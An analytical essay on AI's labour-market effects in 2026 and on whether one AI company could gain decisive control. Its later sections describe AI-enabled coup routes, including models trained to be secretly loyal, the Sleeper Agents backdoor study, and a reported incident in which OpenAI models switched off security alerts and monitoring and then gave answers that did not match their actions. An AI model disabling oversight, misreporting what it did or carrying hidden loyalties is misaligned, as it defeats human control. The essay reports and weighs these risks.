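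In May 2026 Sam Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour at very large scale.

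In July, Huang told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI could destroy half of American jobs (*Nvidia CEO*, 2026). He was rejecting a stronger forecast than Amodei's, which was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a much smaller number.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Still running |
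| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Still running |
| Altman, June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs will go away | None | Missed so far, by his own account |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar computer tasks | February to August 2027 | Still running |
| Altman, May 2026 | A jobs apocalypse is unlikely | None | Still running |
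| Huang, July 2026 | AI will create jobs on balance | None | Still running |

None of these forecasts has been met. The hopeful ones fit the figures so far, but they have no deadlines, so they can't strictly be met or missed. Amodei and Suleyman deserve some credit for giving dates.

Suleyman's forecast will be hard to judge even in August 2027, because "automated" can mean that AI is able to do a task or that employers let it do the task. Tests of AI on office work could support the forecast if it is about ability, but if it is about use, employers would have to hand over most of their desk work to AI within about eight months.

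Amodei's "could" also lets him say, if unemployment is still 4% in June 2030, that he only described a risk. It therefore matters how likely he thought it was, since a 5% risk calls for very different policies than a 60% risk.

### What 10% unemployment would mean

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026. The labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, was 169.8 million in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment of 10% would therefore mean

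$$(10\% - 4.0\%) \times 169.8 \text{ million} \approx 10.2 \text{ million}$$

more people out of work than now, on top of the nearly 7 million who already are. At 20% the increase would be about 27 million. To reach even the lower figure by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by more than 240,000 people every month from now on. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it fell by about 350,000 in total.

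AI could also eliminate as many entry-level jobs as Amodei forecasts, and ruin the prospects of a generation of graduates, without bringing unemployment anywhere near 10%. For entry-level losses alone to add 10.2 million unemployed, there would have to be more than 20 million such jobs to begin with, and everyone who lost one would have to fail to find other work.

Employers had 6,000 fewer jobs in November than in October, although analysts had expected about 90,000 more, and the unemployment rate fell partly because people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Official figures show that the labour force shrank by a million in a year, which might suggest that people are giving up on finding work.

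The economist Guy Berger thinks this decline is probably not real. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026), he explains that the Bureau adopted new population estimates in January without revising its earlier figures. An experimental series that corrects for the change shows the labour force growing by 337,000. That growth is still slow, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, and Berger expects occasional months with small job losses. On his account, the weak job growth mainly reflects a shortage of new workers, which AI did not cause.

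The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for AI's effects in the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should shrink relative to the rest. A standard measure of such change is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| s_{i,\text{now}} - s_{i,\text{then}} \right|,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of workers in occupation $i$. If programmers went from 3% of workers to 2%, and nurses from 2% to 3%, $D$ would be 1%. The Budget Lab's researchers examined the 33 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and found broad stability, as they explained in an article for Brookings. An update from June 2026 again found only modest effects, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

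This is good evidence against mass displacement. But a company that stops hiring 23-year-old programmers and keeps its older ones hardly changes the mix of occupations, so the method could easily miss a problem that affects only young workers.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence of such a problem comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from the payroll provider ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022.

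Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%.$$

The gap for younger workers was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

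Both findings can be true because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Slightly more than half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so the missing jobs, though a serious loss for new graduates, amount to only roughly 1% of all employment in the sample.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in other occupations. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do tasks outright, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. High interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, which is the best reason to suspect AI.

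But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They note that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They also note that exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so a bad market for graduates in general could look like an effect of AI.

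Before any adjustment, young people's employment did 18 percentage points worse in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point loss to a 3-point gain. However, adjusting for the share of graduates may remove some of AI's real effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so employment in jobs that need a degree may be doing worse because AI can do part of the work.

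A gap can also open between two groups without either one shrinking. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers with older ones in the government's monthly household survey and finds a gap of about 13%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed.

### Graduates and job seekers

Studies of new graduates seem to contradict one another. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because of a shift to lower-paying sectors.

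Larry Fink of BlackRock had worried that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 could be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

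These results are more consistent than they appear. Fairlie and Wu studied graduates of all subjects, so the average might not show difficulties among those most exposed to AI. A computer science graduate who takes a lower-paid job in a shop also counts as employed, so the unemployment rate may not capture much of the damage.

Research conflicts on whether unemployment has risen more among workers in occupations exposed to AI. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July 2026 and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Lichtenberg reports. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment since late 2022 had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities,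 especially among the young. McCrory's finding is based on what people use Claude for and Kaymak's on what AI could do, which may explain some of the difference.

Kaymak also found that workers in exposed occupations weren't losing or leaving their jobs any faster. They were taking longer to find new ones. A simple model shows how this raises unemployment. If a share $s$ of workers lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

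$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}.$$

With $s$ at 1.5% and $f$ at 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If $f$ falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 5.7%, even though employers aren't laying off a larger share of their workers.

McCrory accepted that hiring of young people had softened in jobs highly exposed to AI. He attributes the lack of wider damage mainly to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks done by Claude, and people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027.

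McCrory published findings that fit badly with his chief executive's warnings, which counts in his favour. But Anthropic sells AI to employers and faces public anger about jobs, so a reassuring result isn't against its interests. Amodei's deadline runs to 2030, so both men could still be right.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure measures only what AI could do, so a more direct method is to find out who uses it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, accounting and customer support. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment up to December 2024, then compared changes in these outcomes between people and workplaces that had adopted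 chatbots and similar ones that hadn't.

Chatbots had close to zero average effect on pay and recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect above 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains in productivity showed no effect. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Some users changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

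Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back more than others, even on young recruits. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should be concentrated in the workplaces that used them.

That is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for young workers' troubles, but the records end two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do a day's programming. The comparison could also miss effects beyond the firms using AI. A company might delay hiring because it expects AI to improve, or lose business to a rival that uses it.

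American evidence on the same question points to the opposite conclusion. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters by looking for AI skills in job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well this method identifies who uses a chatbot. An employer can buy chatbots for every clerk without advertising for an AI specialist.

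AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some office jobs, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. There is no good evidence that it has reduced total employment.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, counted nearly 55,000 in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, the Miami Herald reported. In May 2026 AI was the most cited reason for the first time, with 38,579 planned cuts, according to another Miami Herald article. By June the total for the year was 87,714, Barchart reported.

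These numbers are growing quickly, but they are small relative to the US economy. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and even the May figure is about 2% of that.

The count also relies on what employers say, and they have reasons to exaggerate. Blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive sound more modern and competent than admitting to hiring too many people or losing customers. Critics call this exaggeration "AI washing". Altman agreed in February 2026 that it happens, according to Fortune (2026), though he also expected AI to displace more workers in the future. AI could already do translation and simple customer support before December 2025, so the investor Marc Andreessen overstated the case when he said it wasn't good enough before then to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting.

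Fortune also described a survey of thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment at their companies in the previous three years. If most executives say this in a confidential survey while some publicly blame AI for job cuts, that fits the charge of AI washing but doesn't prove it, because a few large companies could account for most of the cuts.

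Employers may also have reasons to hide AI's role. A company that fears a public backlash can call its layoffs a restructuring, and a job it never advertises won't appear in any count of layoffs. Official records avoid some of these problems. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. California has an unusually large number of technology companies, so this may be an early sign of wider job losses or just a downturn in one industry.

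### Slow diffusion

Sceptics can use the employment figures to argue that superintelligence has not arrived. If machines could outperform the best people at nearly everything, the argument goes, employers would be replacing workers in huge numbers, and they are not doing so.

The main reply is that an invention affects employment only once people use it, and people adopt inventions slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

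A rough calculation shows how much slow adoption could hide. Suppose each daily user saves an hour in an eight-hour day, and nobody else saves anything. The total saving is

$$16\% \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 2\%$$

of all working time. US output per hour normally grows by that much in a year, and unemployment doesn't usually rise as a result.

Organisations adapt slowly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue. A bank, for example, has to connect a new system to its old ones, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake.

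Most Danish employers in the 11 exposed occupations had already adopted chatbots in some way, but pay and hours hadn't changed. Even at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained people to use them, only 28% of workers used one every day. Reorganising work around a tool takes longer than buying it. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this with the 1980s, when companies bought computers for years before productivity statistics improved.

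Slow adoption is a better explanation for a small effect on jobs if AI is a very capable tool than if it is superintelligent. Much of the delay comes from cognitive work, such as redesigning procedures, writing software that connects systems and persuading cautious managers. A superintelligence would be better than people at that work, so it could speed up its own adoption. Laws, contracts and distrust would still slow adoption. But if an AI company has to send human engineers to customers' offices to make its model useful, that is some evidence that the model isn't superintelligent.

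The employment figures are therefore moderate evidence against the claim that superintelligence is already in wide use, but they provide little evidence about whether a company has built such a system without releasing it.

### Why the effects could come late and suddenly

The labour market was calm in 2026 but may not be in 2028. In 2025 Axios reported that Amodei and others expected companies to first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their staff with AI agents. The change would come "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year". The 2026 figures show no sudden change, but the weakness in junior hiring looks like the first stage.

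Reliability is one reason to expect a sudden change. Suppose a job takes 20 steps in a row and a mistake at any step spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes the job with probability $p^{20}$.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that is 95% reliable needs constant supervision and may save no labour, while one that is 99.9% reliable might be more dependable than the employee. Steady improvement in AI could therefore have almost no effect on a job for years and then quickly make it cheap to automate. Jobs would not all reach that point at the same time, because they differ in how many steps they have and how serious mistakes are.

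Job losses could also cluster around recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the 1980s, most of the decline in routine jobs in the United States happened in or around recessions. Companies put off unpleasant reorganisations while business is good, and with unemployment at 4%, they have not yet had to find out how many workers they could do without.

Competition could also lead companies to adopt AI faster, even if many managers disliked it. If one insurer uses AI to halve the cost of handling claims, its rivals may have to follow quickly or lose customers.

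These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show that a sudden loss is coming. A forecast of disaster is also very hard to refute if the disaster is always just ahead, which is another reason to hold Amodei to 2030. Until then, his forecast would look more likely if layoffs in exposed occupations started to rise, if firms that use AI shed more workers than similar firms that don't, and if the gap spread to older workers.

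There may be an early sign of the last of these. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyzed firms observed since 2021, employment of people aged 26 to 30 did about 7 points worse in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In their main sample, which goes back to 2018, the difference was about 5 points and could easily be due to chance.

### The falling share of income that goes to pay

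AI could also hurt workers who keep their jobs, if more of the economy's income goes to the owners of companies and machines. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. In December, the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

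The share falls when the value of what people produce in an hour grows faster than what they earn in an hour. In the year to November, hourly wages grew by about 3% and consumer prices by 3.7%, Rainey reports. Output per hour had grown by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. If the prices of everything the country produces rose as fast as consumer prices, the share would change by a factor of

$$\frac{1.03}{1.021 \times 1.037} \approx 0.973.$$

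A share of 51% would drop to 49.6% in a year. The three figures don't cover quite the same workers, months or prices, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the share could fall this much without an unusual jump in productivity. Wages rose more slowly than prices, which is more unusual.

AI may be one reason for that. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily, but found no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners lost the most. If the paper is right, employers are keeping their staff but paying them less than they otherwise would.

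That conflicts with the Danish study and with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that the adjustment came through employment, not base pay. Even if Apollo's estimate is correct, it is too small to explain the fall. Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year, which they call a conservative lower bound. That is less than 0.1% of US gross domestic income, which is more than $30 trillion.

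Factors other than AI could explain the fall in workers' share of income, which has drifted downwards since about 1970. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition, earlier kinds of automation and the growing dominance of a few very profitable companies, all of which began long before ChatGPT.

The AI boom could also lower labour's share of income even if nobody lost their job or took a pay cut. Nvidia earns enormous profits with relatively few employees, and those profits raise total income much more than total pay. Gross domestic income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows as companies fill data centres with expensive chips that may last only a few years.

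## Whether one company could end up in control

The owners of AI companies could take a growing share of income and still compete fiercely. Some of the leaders fear something worse, that a single company, usually not their own, will get so far ahead that neither its rivals nor a government can stop it.

### What the leaders say

In the July interview where he announced the singularity, Sam Altman named "AI authoritarianism" as one of the biggest risks from AI. According to 茄子's Chinese transcript, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), he feared that a few people or companies would decide they needed to control the world. He also said that people who trade freedom for safety have always ended up worse off in the long run. ABC News took his remark about rivals' "quite terrifying" visions as criticism of their warnings about AI. He may instead have been objecting to their remedy, if he thinks they want to restrict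 powerful AI to a few careful people or companies. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that people believed he meant Dario Amodei when he made a similar complaint on another podcast in August.

Altman had been much calmer a year earlier. In 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in one or a few companies, but now expected it to make everyone who embraced it more powerful (The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show*). By April 2026 he saw two possible futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence and one in which people would hold power in a decentralised way (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). In November he said AI could go badly wrong if people lost control of it or if "one person or company or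 country gets way too powerful" (TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*). He had told Carlson that his view might change again, so he isn't being inconsistent, but Anthropic also became a much stronger competitor in the meantime.

OpenAI's charter has long committed the company to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman's answer to that danger is to make AI cheap and plentiful for everyone. That spreads the use of AI but not control over it, because people who rely on ChatGPT still depend on OpenAI for its price, rules and next version. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Altman's warning came from a laboratory that keeps its own models closed. This is slightly unfair, because although OpenAI's best models remain closed, in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download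 and run.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries first about authoritarian governments, then calls AI companies, his own industry, "the next tier of risk", as Axios reported. They own large data centres, train the best models and know most about using them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He thinks they mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy needs would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for a company to build. But he suggests a company could use its products to brainwash customers, and he wants the public to look closely at how AI companies govern themselves.

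Fortune called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, since the work Anthropic does to make its models safe also makes them more reliable for business. That may be fair to the essay as a whole, but its warning that AI companies could brainwash their users is hard to explain as marketing.

### Altman's three paths

In mid-October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry has discussed for developing superintelligence safely. The Information reported his remarks on 19 October in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A detailed account by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, cites two people who knew what he had said.

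He favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Companies could keep developing AI, but models above a certain capability level would have to pass inspections and meet safety rules, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had proposed such a body in 2023, with powers to demand audits and track computing power and energy use.

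He called another proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, who suggested about ten years ago that AI should have something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The main AI companies would merge, or at least pool their results, and supply new models to the countries taking part.

The last of the three endgames Altman described to staff was the "Eliezer plan", named after Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, the first company whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to deprive every other developer of computing power, and "melts everyone else's GPUs". Altman said he mentioned it for completeness. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

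The phrase about GPUs goes back to Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that two years after one group could destroy the world with AI, five more would be able to, so the first group would have to stop the others. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs", and he had spoken of melting them in a published discussion in 2021. He added that he didn't advocate this, but meant it as a rough indication of how powerful the act, and the AI behind it, would need to be. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains that the aim was to prevent later AGIs that might not share human values.

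Altman's label is misleading because Yudkowsky's example was about preventing extinction, while the plan Altman described is about crushing competitors. Yudkowsky also now campaigns for an international treaty that would stop every company, including the leader. According to one report, some OpenAI employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has links with some of its leading people, but this is only their inference.

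The second path also ends with a single developer. A merged laboratory would have no rival to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative, so the outcome would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its managers. It would still be better than the third path, because governments would have agreed to it in advance. Altman told staff that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to support, and that the first two require enormous coordination between companies or governments.

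### The argument for a decisive lead

Nobody in this debate has to believe that superintelligence exists today. The argument is about what happens if one company gets close to it first:

1. One company automates AI research before the others do.
2. Its lead grows before they can copy what it did.
3. The lead becomes large enough to give it control over its rivals and over governments.
4. No government stops it in time.

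Together, these claims imply that one company could end up in control. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this idea its standard form. It defines a project as having a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In a slightly weaker sense, a lead is decisive if it lets its holder impose its will on its rivals.

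Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mainly on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few days, a second project would probably be too far behind to matter. If the change took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. A change lasting months or a few years could lead to either outcome, because the gaps between competitors in past technology races have typically been about that long.

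If each of the four premises has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 6% chance. At 80% for each premise, the chance is about 41%. Even a 6% chance of an outcome this bad would be alarming, so the argument deserves attention even if its conclusion is improbable.

### How a lead grows

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. Then AI starts doing its research, and for the next six months it moves at four times the normal pace. If $L$ is the initial lead, $v$ and $u$ are the speeds of the leader and its rivals, and $T$ is the time that passes, the new lead in months of normal progress is

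$$L + (v-u)\,T = 3 + (4-1)\times 6 = 21.$$

The rivals may also speed up, however. They might automate their own research three months after the leader does, once they reach the same level. Or they might all speed up at once, for instance because someone publishes the method.

| What rivals do | Lead after six months, in months of normal progress | Time rivals need to reach the leader's present level |
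|---|---|---|
| Stay at the normal pace | 21 | 21 months |
| Speed up fourfold three months after the leader | 12 | 3 months |
| Speed up fourfold at the same time as the leader | 3 | About three weeks |

In the middle case, the rivals are still three months behind, but three months now bring as much progress as a year did at the ordinary pace. A government that compared only release dates would not notice that the gap in capability had grown. A bank defending itself with the second-best model might face attacks from a far more capable one.

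So the second premise can hold to some degree even when every rival keeps up. It holds fully only if the leader can keep its method secret, and AI companies have not been very good at that. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that worked in a similar way. Staff take what they know to new employers, and rivals who learn that something is possible have a better idea of where to look. A company with a million AI systems doing its research would have less to fear from staff leaving, but theft might be a bigger problem, because a spy who copied the model would have copied all of those researchers.

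### Leads in 2026

The public rankings show a close race. On 28 October the independent tester Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users, at the top of its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1…*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, but found that it scored about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

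These results are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. If its rivals had kept to Anthropic's old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 11 months on them in a year, and Google could hardly have taken first place at the end of that year. Either the other companies have sped up too, or Anthropic has kept much of its gain in models that it hasn't released. The second premise looks weak if the others have sped up, but outsiders can't tell how weak it is if Anthropic is holding back its best models.

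Open-weight models also limit a monopoly, because a company can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The cybersecurity gap matters more here, because hacking is one of the few skills that could turn a software lead directly into power over other people's systems.

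Both estimates compare open-weight models with what outsiders can test. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April and launched a model of the same class for general use in June. Adding a similar two-month delay to Raschka's three months gives a five-month gap between a company's newest model and the best one anyone can download. The delay would grow if Anthropic's pause on releasing its most advanced models lasted.

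Such a pause could also slow the followers. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including the maker of Kimi, of distilling Claude through thousands of fake accounts. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so the three-month gap may depend partly on the leaders continuing to sell their best models.

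Downloading a model doesn't give someone the computing power of the company that made it. A university could download Kimi and run a few copies, while a frontier company could run a million copies of its own model. Open-weight models therefore protect people better against a company that withholds a capability than against one that has far more chips.

OpenAI said in June that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028, alongside its own staff (OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*). Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research dramatically and may reach that point sooner. If automation happens at all, some company will be first, so the first premise is close to certain. But companies will probably automate research one task at a time, and two companies could each be ahead on different tasks.

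### From a lead to control

A 21-month lead would give a company an overwhelming commercial advantage. In March 2025, 21 months ago, METR estimated that the best model could complete software tasks about an hour long half the time. Today's models often manage tasks of a day or more, and few customers would pay for the older model if they could have the newer one. But a company with today's models still could not defeat an army or ignore a court, even if everybody else had only the models of March 2025. The third premise holds only if the months of the lead bring much more powerful advances than the last 21 months did.

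The United States had a longer lead in nuclear weapons, a far more obvious tool of coercion. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The monopoly didn't give the United States control over its rival, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it didn't want another war. In 1946 the Americans proposed handing nuclear technology to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened only in 1957, when three countries had the bomb. This is a discouraging precedent for Altman's preferred path.

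A superintelligence might find means of control that nobody has thought of, and no historical comparison can rule this out. But the company would still need physical supplies. Asked in July what limited OpenAI's growth most, Altman said transistors and then electricity, according to 茄子. Other companies make the chips, and governments can cut the power to a data centre.

That affects the plan he described to his staff. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled in a year and one company bought every new one, it would own at least two thirds of them. Its rivals would still have the chips they started with, and would have had a year to complain to competition authorities. Nvidia would also have good reason to refuse the order, since a single customer could dictate its prices. A company could more plausibly use economic power to make its rivals irrelevant than to leave them with no chips.

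Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe more direct routes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and police officers, who can refuse. AI that does their work removes this obstacle. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to a particular person, and those models could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a few people at the leading company could keep its best system to themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack computers and design weapons.

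Only the last of these routes depends on a long lead. A company that was barely ahead, or even slightly behind, could still carry out the secret version if the army and the ministries used its models. Close competition is therefore less protection than it seems, and a government would be wise to buy from several companies. The danger may also come from one executive or a small group of engineers acting against the rest of the company, so a trustworthy board would not be enough. Davidson and his colleagues recommend, among other things, independent checks for hidden loyalties and rules that stop any one person from directing the most capable systems alone.

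Some evidence suggests that a hidden loyalty could survive such checks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. But a date is a very simple trigger, and a model that had to judge when a coup would succeed might reveal its loyalty much sooner.

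The argument also assumes that the company controls its own AI. 虎嗅网 describes two incidents in October in which OpenAI models helping to repair systems wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring, then gave answers that didn't match what they had done. OpenAI had no good explanation. These may have been ordinary mistakes, but a company that can't explain what its models did during a repair should be cautious about assuming that they would carry out a takeover as instructed. With a far more capable system, the attempt might leave nobody at the company in charge.

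The fourth premise is doubtful at present, because The Information reports that the US government is already setting up its first system for policing superintelligence developers. But government intervention wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. If the government took over the leading company's best system and gave a president sole command of it, it would prevent corporate control but open the first of Davidson's routes.

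### Racing to prevent a monopoly

Fear of a rival's monopoly can also be a reason to race. If Anthropic might gain a decisive lead and misuse it, OpenAI protects the world by keeping up, and slowing down would be irresponsible. Altman seems to accept some version of this argument, since he told staff in October that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

Altman had sounded different in September, when he said that a company's safety measures shouldn't depend on what its rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). He told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace. A week later he promised the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). These statements are compatible with keeping up with rivals if he means to keep up in general and stop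 for specific dangers. The two aims conflict when a danger appears while a rival is catching up, which is when a promise to slow down would matter.

The argument for racing is reasonable if the rival would misuse a monopoly and keeping up makes that less likely, but any company can make the same argument about any other. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that the company's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He acknowledged Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, then warned that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor to fear. Their rivalry has so far prevented a monopoly, but it has also made them all move faster.

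Companies also use the argument to justify more than it supports. A close second can prevent a monopoly as well as a leader can, so fear of Anthropic is a reason for OpenAI to stay near the front but not to pull ahead. Second place does become risky once AI research speeds itself up, because a three-month gap may suddenly equal a year's progress. But every other company can say the same, and if they all aim for first place, the winner may get the lead they were trying to prevent. An agreed limit on capability, which Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November, would address the fear directly.

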